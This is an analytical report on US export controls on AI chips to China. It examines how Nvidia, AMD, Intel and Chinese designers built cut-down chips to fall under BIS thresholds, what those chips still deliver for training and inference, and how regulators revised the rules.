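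The memory bus is more likely to be 448 bits wide. TechRadar reports 28 memory chips, fourteen on each side of the board. In that layout, each pair of chips normally shares one 32-bit channel, so fourteen pairs make 448 bits. At that width, a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s requires a memory speed of just under 25 gigabits per second per pin. The RTX 5090 runs the same type of memory at 28 gigabits per second per pin, which would give this card 1,568 GB/s.

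The memory is probably slower to keep the card below 1,400 GB/s, since its bandwidth falls just under that limit, though this is an inference from the specification. Running memory reliably at full speed could also be harder with chips on both sides of the board, but the RTX Pro 6000, the full version sold outside China, also has chips on both sides and runs them at 28 Gbps. Tom's Hardware explains the card as a whole differently, saying Nvidia noticed that people already used the RTX 5090 for AI and added memory to sell it at a higher profit margin. Both explanations can be true, since the desire for higher profit margins explains the 84 GB and the export limit explains the bandwidth.

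Nvidia's public comments are less specific. Asked about Chinese orders for the card, a spokesperson complained to The Indian Express about "outdated US export controls" and China's own limits on American imports, but did not explain why the memory runs at this speed.

#### How the card is classified

The specifications on the product page aren't enough to determine whether the Pro 5500 falls under 3A090. The Indian Express calls it export-compliant and describes its performance as similar to the 6000D's, based on specifications that Reuters had seen. The number of cores isn't enough to work out its TPP, because the RTX 5090 and the 5090 D have the same number of cores but different TPPs.

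If the Pro 5500 does matrix arithmetic as fast as the RTX 5090, its TPP is about 6,700 and it falls under 3A090.a, even as a workstation card. Nvidia would then need a licence to sell it in China or would have to use the Notified Advanced Computing exception. If Nvidia slowed the matrix arithmetic as it did in the 5090 D, the TPP is below 4,800, and the card falls outside the entry if it is neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The second possibility better fits the card's reported similarity to the 6000D, but a buyer or an official would want to see the matrix speed before relying on it.

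Classifying the card as a workstation product instead of a data-centre product doubles the total processing performance (TPP) it can have without needing a licence under 3A090. The die measures about 750 square millimetres. At that size, a data-centre card must stay below a TPP of 2,400, while a workstation card can go up to just under 4,800.

Some of Nvidia's marketing is in tension with that classification. According to the product page, a customer can divide the card into two independent halves, and "in rack-mounted deployments" more users can then share the same hardware. Data centres keep servers in racks, though companies also use racks for workstations that employees operate remotely. The reported orders suggest data-centre use more clearly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million cards, and three people told The Indian Express that Chinese companies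 want them mainly for inference. However, the exclusion depends on how the maker designed and marketed the product, and doesn't mention what customers do with it.

The card costs about $11,400. Nvidia has told customers to expect samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from early 2027. Unlike the 6000D, the card isn't exclusive to China, so Nvidia can sell the remaining cards elsewhere if BIS changes the rule again. This reduces the risk that hurt Nvidia with the H20.

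The classification now affects more than direct sales to China. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a rule that BIS released in November 2026 requires a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China. That is the combined TPP of about 760 H200s. The rule generally covers chips under 3A090 and the computers that contain them, so it would presumably not apply to workstation cards that fall outside the entry, however many a data centre installed.

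### The inference chip that Nvidia denies planning

In August 2026, Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* described another route into China. Two Nvidia employees said the company planned to start shipping small batches of a chip tailored for Chinese customers by the end of the year, and that several customers had already placed orders. The chip was a language processing unit (LPU), a type of inference processor that Nvidia bases on technology from the start-up Groq.

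On August 20, Nvidia called the reporting incorrect and said, "We have no LPU sales in the China market today", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026). It also said that it had no China-specific LPU on its roadmap. The public evidence for the chip is therefore an anonymous claim that the company has rejected, which is not enough to count it as a cut-down product.

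Nvidia's denial that it had a China-specific LPU does not rule out sales of its standard LPU in China. The original report claimed that Nvidia had left the silicon unchanged and altered only the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*. But Nvidia also said that it had no LPU sales there at the time.

Groq's LPU keeps a model's weights in small, very fast memory on the processor die, spread over many chips. The bandwidth limits that Intel described to its customers, like the one in the January 2026 rule, count traffic to DRAM, which is a separate type of memory. An LPU could therefore read its weights extremely quickly without that traffic counting toward the limit. It would still have to pass the tests for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and limiting it only in software would be a poor way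 to pass them if customers could remove the limit.

### How quickly the products appeared

| Product | Control it answered | First public appearance | Time since the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Rule of October 2022 | November 2022 | 1 month |
| H800 | Rule of October 2022 | March 2023 | 5 months |
| H20 | Rule of October 2023 | Press reports in November 2023, orders in early 2024 | 3 weeks to the reports |
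| RTX 4090 D | Rule of October 2023 | December 2023 | 10 weeks |
| RTX 5090 D | Rule of October 2023 | January 2025 | Launched together with the RTX 5090 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Letter of April 2025 | Mid-2025 | About 3 months |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | Letter of April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Apparently the letter of April 2025 | September 2026 | 17 months |

The one month between the rule and the A800 slightly understates how long Nvidia had to prepare. In late August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that licences were needed for the A100, the H100 and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore knew the two relevant properties about six weeks before BIS published the rule. It later said that it had begun producing the A800 in the third quarter.

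A completely new processor usually takes years to develop. These products took weeks or months because Nvidia reused dies it already had. If a company can get below a threshold by switching off part of an existing chip, rule-writers should expect the first compliant product within a few months, or sooner if the company has seen the criteria in advance.

### AMD, Intel and Chinese designers

Intel responded to the 2022 rule as precisely as Nvidia did. In July 2023 it launched a China version of its Gaudi 2 AI chip with 21 network ports instead of 24. Each port carries 100 gigabits per second in each direction, or 25 GB/s in total. The original's 24 ports therefore reach 600 GB/s, the rule's threshold. The China version's 21 ports carry 525 GB/s, and the connection to the server adds 64, for a total of 589. A 22nd port would have raised the total to 614, so 21 was the most the rule allowed.

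After the 2023 rule, Intel planned two China versions of its next chip, Gaudi 3, for release in 2024. Intel's published specifications gave them the same 128 GB of memory and the same memory bandwidth as the standard version, but a much lower power limit, which is consistent with the steep cut in arithmetic speed that the new TPP threshold required. Nvidia made the same choice with the H20.

AMD made a reduced-performance chip for China called the MI308. After the letters of April 2025, the chip needed a licence, and AMD warned that this could cost it up to $800 million in stock and purchase commitments. AMD had earlier tried to sell another chip in China, which press reports called the MI309. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that AMD had hoped the government would approve that chip because it was less powerful than the version sold elsewhere, but officials told the company to get a licence.

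It isn't clear where the MI309 stood relative to the thresholds. It may have fallen under 3A090.b and so depended on the Notified Advanced Computing exception. To use the exception for China, an exporter has to notify BIS before the sale, and BIS can then require a licence. A supplier that designs for this range can therefore spend money on a product without knowing whether BIS will allow the sale. A supplier that stays completely below the published thresholds can classify the product itself, although the 2025 letters show that BIS can still intervene later.

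Chinese chip designers have faced the same thresholds for a different reason. Many depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and its factories use American technology. US rules cover some foreign-made products that depend on such technology, so TSMC can need a licence to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese company, even if the company designed it in China.

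The Shanghai company Biren had advertised a total transfer rate of 640 GB/s for its BR100 chip. In November 2022, the Financial Times reported that Biren's website listed 576 GB/s after that October's rule. Engineers at Alibaba were reportedly slowing down a design as well. After the 2023 rule, two other designers, MetaX and Enflame, submitted less powerful designs to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with the restrictions, Reuters reported in June 2024.

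Chinese designers that lowered their chips' specifications so TSMC could make them gave up more than Nvidia did. Nvidia can still sell the full version of a chip everywhere else, but these companies have no full version to sell unless another factory can make it. The change didn't protect Biren for long. BIS added the company to the Entity List in October 2023, and it then needed a licence for TSMC's services however fast its chips were.

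### What a designer can still gain below the limits

The companies started from chips they already had. A designer could also start from the rule and search for the best chip it allows. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) did this for large language model inference in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*. They identified which chip features are constrained by the limits on TPP, device bandwidth and performance density. They then searched the compliant designs by varying the other features, and compared the results with a restricted chip.

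Their best designs were 4 per cent faster at prefill, the stage at which a model processes the user's prompt, and 27 per cent faster at decoding, when it writes the answer. This fits the rule, which directly limits the arithmetic that prefill mainly depends on but leaves designers freer to speed up data movement, which matters more for decoding.

The 27 per cent gain is over a chip that is already restricted, so it doesn't mean that a compliant chip can match an H100. These are also optimised designs from a study, and a company that built one would have to pay for a new die instead of reusing an existing one. Still, the figure suggests that the first cut-down chips are a poor guide for rule-writers judging a threshold, because they are quick adaptations and a designer with a few years and a stable rule could do better.

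Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well different measures predict a chip's real performance. Chips with the same theoretical computing speed can perform very differently, and adding suitable limits on chip architecture reduces that variation. In the best case, the range of performance among designs was 42.4 times narrower with a combined measure than with theoretical speed alone. When the range is narrower, designers gain less by improving features the rule doesn't cover.

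They advise rule-writers to start with the architecture by deciding which uses to restrict, finding out which chip features those uses depend on, and setting limits on those features. They argue that this could also replace the current distinction between data-centre and other chips, which depends on marketing. For example, a rule could describe a type of gaming chip whose architecture makes it poor at AI, and companies could sell chips of that type freely.

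That would address the RTX Pro 5500 more directly than an argument over what counts as a workstation. It would also require BIS to know a good deal about chip design and to keep that knowledge current as AI models change. A gaming chip that runs today's models poorly might run the next ones better, especially if developers have many such chips and a reason to adapt their software to them.

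## Measuring what a cut-down chip still gives its buyer

A chip's TPP helps determine whether it needs a licence, but it is a poor guide to how much useful work the chip can do. To judge whether a threshold achieved its purpose, rule-writers have to compare the cut-down chip with the original on the work that buyers want to do. They can make that comparison in three ways:

- **Per chip:** how much work one chip does in an hour. This matters most when the buyer is short of chips, space or electricity.
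- **Per dollar:** how much work a given budget pays for. A buyer with money can make up for slower chips by getting more of them.
- **Per cluster:** how much work thousands of linked chips do together. This can be much less than the sum of what they do separately, because chips have to wait for one another.

The results can differ widely. Nvidia markets its Blackwell chips as 30 times better at inference than the H200. The Institute for Progress adjusted for price and compared both generations on equal terms. It found them roughly equal on many inference workloads, with Blackwell up to 5 times better on those that suit it best and about 1.5 times better in training.

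### What DeepSeek did with the H800

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained the model on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that many of its weights belong to small networks called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) goes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, which saves a lot of arithmetic. However, the experts are spread across many chips, so tokens constantly have to move between chips, and slow links are a bigger problem than they would be for many other models.

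The H800's links carry 400 GB/s, or 200 in each direction, and DeepSeek got about 160 of that in practice. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain how the company adapted:

- It put eight fast network cards in each eight-chip server, to make up for the slower links inside the server with more capacity between servers.
- During training, it avoided tensor parallelism, a technique that splits individual matrix multiplications across chips and requires very frequent exchanges of data.
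- It wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets chips exchange data for one piece of work while they calculate another.
- It changed the model. The experts in each layer were on eight servers, but DeepSeek allowed each token to use experts on at most four of them. A token crosses the network once per server, and the chips inside that server then pass it on over their faster links.
- It sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic.

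With these changes, the main training stage took less than two months. The whole official training run used 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour. That sum excludes earlier research and test runs, so it isn't the full cost of developing the model.

The reported training time is consistent with DeepSeek's other figures. Zhao and colleagues report that training takes about 250 billion operations per token. For the main stage, which used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million chip-hours, that implies 386 trillion operations per second for each chip, close to the 385 trillion they report. All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, though, so this isn't independent confirmation.

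#### What the slower links still cost

Without DualPipe, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. Even with it, DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 computing units for communication. If faster links had freed all 20, each chip would have had 18 per cent more units for arithmetic. The actual gain would probably have been smaller, because those units also handle traffic between servers, which a cluster of H100s would have too.

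DeepSeek's chips reached about 44 per cent of their theoretical 16-bit speed. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for training Llama 3 405B on H100s, which have full-speed links. The comparison overstates how fully DeepSeek used its chips, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high. The two models also have very different designs. A proper test would run the same training job on both chips.

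Still, these results make it hard to argue that slower links made the H800 a poor training chip. They support BIS's 2023 decision to drop interconnect bandwidth from the test. Much of the remaining burden was the skilled engineering needed to work around the slower links, and a buyer with weaker engineers might have lost more performance.

### Why the H20 is bad at training and good at writing answers

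Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed but kept its memory fast. How much this slows a workload depends on how many operations the chip does with each byte it reads from memory.

Every chip has a break-even point, called the ridge point, which is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. If a job needs fewer operations per byte than this, memory limits the speed. If it needs more, arithmetic does. Yihua Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculates the ridge points from the chips' data sheets:

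| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.00 | 3.35 |
| Ridge point (operations per byte) | 74 | about 590 |

Take the earlier example of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, and suppose that both chips reach their theoretical speeds.

1. **Writing an answer for one user.** At two operations per byte, both chips are far below their ridge points, so memory sets the pace. The H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds per token and the H100 needs 20.9, which makes the H20 19 per cent faster.
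2. **Reading a prompt.** The chip can process all the tokens in a prompt together and use each weight for every one of them. A prompt of 10,000 tokens means about 20,000 operations per byte, so arithmetic sets the pace. The H20 takes 4.7 seconds and the H100 takes 0.7.
3. **Training.** The chip again processes thousands of tokens together, so the H100 has the same advantage of about 6.7 times.

A user who sends that prompt to an H20 waits four seconds longer for the first word, but the rest of the answer comes faster. The H20 catches up after about 1,200 tokens. It therefore suits long answers to short prompts and is a poor choice for summarising long documents.

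In a simulation in *SPAD* (2025), cutting an H100's memory bandwidth by 40 per cent made the chip only 17 per cent slower at processing prompts, which supports the second step.

Before mass production began, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) claimed in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of the China chips (the H20, according to their headline) was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at language model inference. The H20 has 19 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H100, so a speedup of about that size is plausible when generating answers for a few users at a time, but not for inference in general.

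#### Serving many users

Serving many users together raises the number of operations per byte, because they share each reading of the weights. For the same 70-billion-weight model, and counting only the time to read the weights and do the arithmetic, the theoretical speeds are:

| Users served together | Operations per byte | H20 (trillion operations per second) | H100 (trillion operations per second) | Faster chip |
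|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 6.7 | H20, by 19% |
| 32 | 64 | 256 | 214 | H20, by 19% |
| 64 | 128 | 296 | 429 | H100, by 45% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 296 | 1,979 | H100, 6.7 times |

The H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. In practice, the H20 can stay ahead with more users than that, because the chip also has to read stored data about each conversation, which users can't share. In a mixture-of-experts model, users also share fewer weights because their tokens go to different experts.

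Liu modelled both effects for a DeepSeek-type model on 16 H20s. With 64 users, the model needed about 11 operations per byte, far below the H20's ridge point of 74, where arithmetic speed replaces memory bandwidth as the limit. If the chips used 80 per cent of their memory bandwidth, they would use 12 per cent of their arithmetic speed. Most of the arithmetic capacity that Nvidia removed would therefore have been idle for this job.

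The H100 already had the opposite imbalance, with high computing power relative to its memory bandwidth. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the H100 has a higher ridge point than its predecessor, the A100, so memory limits it over a wider range of the work of generating answers.

#### Measurements

The figures so far are modelled or simulated, but Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured H20s against H800s in *AReaL-Hex*, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The H800 is a reasonable stand-in for the H100 here because it has the same memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed at the bit lengths AI uses.

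They converted the results into costs, using rents of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800. The H20 generated 2.72 times as much text per dollar, while the H800 did 3.12 times as much training per dollar. Taking the rents back out gives the speed per chip:

| Comparison | Generating text | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Per chip, from data sheets | H20 1.19 times as fast | H800 6.7 times as fast |
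| Per chip, implied by the measurements | H20 0.95 times as fast | H800 8.9 times as fast |
| Per dollar, measured | H20 2.72 times as good | H800 3.12 times as good |

So the H20's advantage in generating text comes from its low rent rather than greater speed. The rents come from another paper, and export controls probably affected them by making H800s scarce. But the H20 would keep this advantage until its rent rose to about $5 an hour.

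The H20 did even worse at training than its data sheet suggests. Yan and colleagues found that five H20s could not match one H800, and attribute this partly to the difficulty of spreading training over more chips. They treat five H20s as theoretically equal to one H800, but on the data-sheet figures five H20s have only 75 per cent of an H800's arithmetic speed, so the five should have been slower even without that difficulty.

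#### An inference chip can still help with training

Reinforcement learning makes the line between training and inference less clear. In this later stage of training, the model writes many answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, which the H20 does well.

Yan and colleagues compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster was at least 1.49 times as fast as either of the others. *StreamRL* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which moving answer generation to 32 H20s in another data centre raised output per unit of hardware cost by 23 to 31 per cent.

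A company that already has some H800s can use H20s to train better models, even though H20s are bad at training by themselves. A regulator who tests the cut-down chip only by itself would miss this.

### Did Tencent show that hardware controls are futile?

In November 2024 the Chinese technology company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that did well on several standard tests. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the code that Tencent published with the model and concluded that better software could overcome controls based on hardware thresholds. They call such controls futile in the paper's subtitle.

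Tencent says in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s. The code is consistent with this, as it uses Nvidia's communication software, a 16-bit number format that older Nvidia chips lack, and a networking feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. But as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the code doesn't show whether the chips were H20s, A100s or H100s, so the identification depends on Tencent's own statement.

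If Tencent's statement is true, a Chinese company can train a strong model on H20s. We can infer much less about what the training cost, because Gupta and colleagues don't report how many chips Tencent used, how long training took or how fast the chips ran. They describe the H20 as having three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is badly misleading for training because the H20 does arithmetic much more slowly.

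Training DeepSeek-V3 in the same time as the original run would take about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s, based on the chips' data sheets, or about 18,000 based on measurements by Yan and colleagues. At the rental prices Yan and colleagues used, the H20s would cost two to three times as much as the H800s. A company like Tencent could afford that, but it couldn't use those chips for anything else during the run.

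Software improvements reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, but they don't remove the advantage of having more computing power. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, lower-precision numbers and a Microsoft program that spreads a model over many chips, but American companies can use the same methods on better chips.

There is evidence that China's total AI computing power was limited. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". In December 2025 the Institute for Progress estimated that, without chip exports to China or smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. The institute was arguing against chip exports, and it made the estimate before the US approved large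 shipments of advanced chips to China, so the actual gap is probably smaller.

Whether the controls were futile depends on what they were for. If the goal was to stop any Chinese company from training a model close to the best American ones, DeepSeek-V3 is strong evidence that they failed, at least as of late 2024. If the goal was to limit how many such models Chinese companies could train, how many experiments they could run and how many users they could serve, one successful model doesn't show whether the controls failed. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* claims that DeepSeek also used smuggled hardware. If so, its achievements don't all reflect what lawful cut-down chips could do.

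Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the US government choose dangerous uses of AI, write tests for them, and train models on restricted hardware to see how well the models perform. BIS could do this with a proposed threshold before publishing it.

### Clusters of desktop cards

The RTX Pro 5500, Nvidia's new workstation card, raises the question of what happens when buyers link very large numbers of weaker chips. The evidence is still thin. In December 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* relayed a report by The Information, a US technology outlet, much of it from unnamed sources:

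- Chinese companies have ordered more than 10 million of the cards. Earlier reports put the orders at more than 3 million.
- Nvidia plans to make 6 million over the next one to two years.
- ByteDance and others found in early tests that large numbers of linked cards could pretrain small models. Pretraining is the first and most computing-intensive stage of training.
- Nvidia was developing a rack for 256 cards, but has put it on hold while it waits for guidance from the US and Chinese governments.

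If each card has a TPP of just under 4,800, the limit for an unlicensed workstation card, it would take about 3.3 cards to match one H200's arithmetic speed and 3.4 to match its memory bandwidth. At $11,000 each, they would cost about $36,000 to $38,000. Six million cards would equal roughly 1.8 million H200s on both measures, about twice the number of advanced chips that the US licensed for China between December 2025 and May 2026.

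This is the best case for the buyer, and it is probably far too generous for training. The RTX 5090, which uses the same processor, lacks Nvidia's fast links and sends data to other cards over an ordinary server connection at about 64 GB/s in each direction. DeepSeek's H800s could send 200 GB/s in each direction, and DeepSeek still had to redesign its software and model. Training a small model requires less traffic between cards, so the reported success in pretraining small models doesn't show that the cards could train a large one efficiently.

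The cards look more useful for inference. Each has 84 GB of memory, enough to hold a fairly large model, and an operator can assign different users to different cards with little communication between the cards. Limits on individual chips do little to stop a buyer from adding inference capacity by using more cards.

The order figure may also be a poor guide to actual sales. Customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need. Ten million cards would cost about $110 billion. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Beijing might not let Chinese companies buy them in bulk.

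### What sales can and can't show

Large sales of a cut-down chip show that buyers still find it useful. According to its annual reports, Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $10.3 billion in the year to January 2024 and $17.1 billion the following year. China's share of revenue fell from 17 to 13 per cent because sales elsewhere grew faster. These totals also include gaming cards, networking equipment and other products.

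Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the new licence requirement stopped shipments, and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion worth. It didn't publish the number of chips, but at the distributors' early 2024 prices of $12,000 to $15,000 a chip, $4.6 billion would be about 300,000 to 380,000 H20s, or more if Nvidia charged less than the distributors.

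CSIS cites analysts' estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. The order of magnitude is plausible, but "grey markets" is an odd description, because Nvidia could lawfully sell these chips directly to most Chinese customers until the rules changed.

Prices give a better idea of which properties buyers value. The H20 sold for about half the price of an H100, far more than its arithmetic speed alone would justify, so buyers were evidently paying for its memory and links too. However, they couldn't lawfully buy an H100 in China, which probably raised the H20's price.

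The main problem with using sales as evidence is that Chinese buyers can't legally choose the original chip. A company that buys an H20 shows that it prefers the chip to a Huawei chip, a smuggled H100 or rented computing power abroad, at the prices it faces, but not that the H20 is nearly as good as the original. Some buyers may also have been stockpiling because they expected the H20 to be restricted next. Sales figures also don't show whether a chip is used to train a model, answer customers' questions or do military work.

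Low sales can be just as misleading, because a government can block imports of chips that its companies still want. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, including remote tracking and shutdown. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. By December, according to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, apparently to help domestic chipmakers.

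## Repairing a rule that has been designed around

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed its 2022 chip rule and wrote in October 2023 that some chips outside the rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. By then Nvidia had been selling the A800 in China for most of a year. BIS has used six kinds of repair since 2022, sometimes several in one rule. In 2025 the government also began to attach prices and conditions to licences.

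### Replacing the control parameter

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the interconnect bandwidth condition from its chip controls. Nvidia had reduced this bandwidth to make the A800 and H800. BIS kept the old threshold for arithmetic speed, which both chips already exceeded, so removing the bandwidth condition was enough to cover them. The press release for the new rule, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), cites public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security.

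Deleting the link-speed parameter also brought the RTX 4090 gaming card under the rule, though BIS had less reason to worry about it. The card was over the arithmetic threshold too, and only its lack of fast links had kept it outside the 2022 rule. The deletion also let Nvidia restore links to full speed, which it did in the H20. Before dropping a parameter, a rule-writer should check which harmless products it kept outside the rule and what a designer could do with it once it is no longer restricted.

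The repair came eleven months after the A800 first appeared. Part of that time went on public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43, covering 78 topics. Several commenters complained that BIS had not consulted industry properly before publishing the 2022 rule. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, but that national security required speed. It also said that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Both sides have a point, because the engineers best placed to spot a workaround in a draft rule often work for the companies that would use it, and showing them the draft gives those companies a head start.

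The 2023 rule contradicts the press release. In response to one comment, BIS writes that it "retains this parameter" (the transfer rate) in 3A090, but the new control text contains only total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The response is probably left over from an earlier draft.

### Adding a second parameter

BIS added a performance density threshold in the same rule to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that together match its performance.

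Suppose a designer could divide an H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main threshold of 4,800, and together they would do the H100's arithmetic. But each would have the H100's density of 19.45, so all four would need a licence. The density test does not apply below a TPP of 1,600, so if the designer divided the H100 into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and would need no licence under 3A090. Ten chips are harder to link and supply with memory than four, so BIS made the workaround harder without eliminating it.

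How a rule combines its parameters matters as much as which ones it uses. Designers could also avoid the 2022 test by lowering a chip's interconnect bandwidth. In 2023 BIS made density an alternative test, so a sufficiently dense chip could need a licence even if it stayed below the 4,800 performance threshold.

The density test rewards suppliers for using more silicon, which wastes factory capacity and does little to reduce what the buyer gets.

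### Requiring notice below the line

The 2023 rule also created a category of less powerful data-centre chips, 3A090.b, that suppliers could sell to China without a licence if they notified BIS first. Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more could be sold on the same terms. BIS thought that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large AI systems with the 3A090.b chips, but considered them less dangerous than those in 3A090.a.

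To use this arrangement, licence exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), the exporter goes through four steps:

1. It gets a written purchase order from the customer, unless it is only sending commercial samples.
2. It checks that neither the customer nor the intended use is military.
3. It files a notification with BIS, which reviews it together with other agencies.
4. After 25 calendar days, it learns whether it may ship or has to apply for a licence. For repeated shipments under one order, it needs to notify BIS only before the first.

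A law-firm analysis, Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), calls this band a "gray zone" because a chip can pass the main test and still lose its exemption if officials think it defeats the rule's original intention. The advantage for BIS was that officials could look at a product before it shipped, without having to predict every possible design.

But Nvidia treated the bottom of the band as the new threshold and designed its next chips to fall below it. The H20, L20 and L2 needed neither a licence nor a notification. Nvidia also kept the RTX 4090 D below 4,800 instead of relying on the exception for the original card. The band did force Nvidia to cut its data-centre chips to less than half of the arithmetic performance they could otherwise have kept, but BIS lost the advance notice it had wanted. Setting the bottom much lower would alert BIS to more redesigned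 chips, but it would also produce many notifications about ordinary products.

### Asking what the product is for

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lowered its thresholds, it excluded chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of up to 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. BIS said this was to keep the new thresholds from catching more and more of these chips as they improved. The exclusion let BIS lower the minimum threshold for data-centre chips from a TPP of 4,800 to 1,600 without restricting most of the gaming market.

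Leaving that market alone has broad political support. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a critic of chip sales to China, said that if this were only about Xbox games, Nvidia could sell as many chips as it wanted, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

Officials can examine a maker's designs and brochures more easily than they can check what the buyer does with the chip. BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, had made purely civilian uses much harder to identify. The weakness of relying on designs and brochures became obvious with the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Chinese companies reportedly want mainly for inference. BIS seems to have expected some difficulty, since it asked the public in 2023 how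 to define the excluded chips more precisely.

### Writing to one company

BIS can bypass the published parameters by sending a company an is-informed letter. On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* (2022) reports that the stated reason was the risk of military use. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) explains that AMD also received a notice and that the published rule followed six weeks later.

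Used this way, a letter stops shipments while officials finish writing the rule. The government acted similarly in October 2023. A new rule was due to take effect in 30 days, but Nvidia disclosed within a week that the government had made the requirement effective immediately for the company's main data-centre chips.

The April 2025 letter on the H20 changed which chips needed a licence, and BIS did not publish the new limits. According to Nvidia, the government did this because buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one.

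Letters are fast and give buyers no time to stockpile. They can also name a product, which avoids disputes over how to calculate its score. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so BIS has to write to each competitor separately. Customers, investors and smaller chip firms have to work out the limits from stock-market filings and press leaks. Nobody outside the government can comment on mistakes before the letter takes effect.

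A letter also does not prevent compliance engineering, because a company has to know the limit to obey it, and its engineers can then design to that limit. Nvidia had the RTX Pro 6000D ready about three months after the H20 letter.

### Presuming that a chip is controlled

Foundries, the chip factories that make dies for other companies, may not know how a customer will package or market the dies. In 2023 BIS gave foundries a list of warning signs to look for. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors, although Huawei could not lawfully buy such dies from TSMC.

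In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof by telling foundries to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process (roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer) was a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on BIS's approved list or otherwise counts as trusted, or if a trusted packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher in later years for some chips without high-bandwidth memory. The 30 billion limit falls between a high-end phone processor, which has about 20 billion transistors, and the H100, which has 80 billion.

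This gives foundries and packaging companies a reason to find out what they are making, because not knowing no longer helps them. It also relies less on a performance figure supplied by the designer. But honest designers have to spend time and money proving that their chips are harmless, and small firms without an established reputation are likely to find this hardest. The system also depends on the honesty of the packaging companies, and designers can stay just below the threshold of 30 billion transistors, as they can with other thresholds.

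The presumption would not have stopped the H20, because Nvidia is a trusted designer and the H20 met the published test. BIS could cover cut-down chips by presuming that any product using the same die as a controlled chip is also controlled until an independent laboratory has tested it. This would catch products like the A800 before they shipped, though BIS would still have to decide what the laboratory should measure.

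### Raimondo's warning and Nvidia's reply

On December 2, 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS, told a defence conference in California that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line and the new chip still let China do AI, she would "control it the very next day" (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). Nvidia was already developing the H20, L20 and L2.

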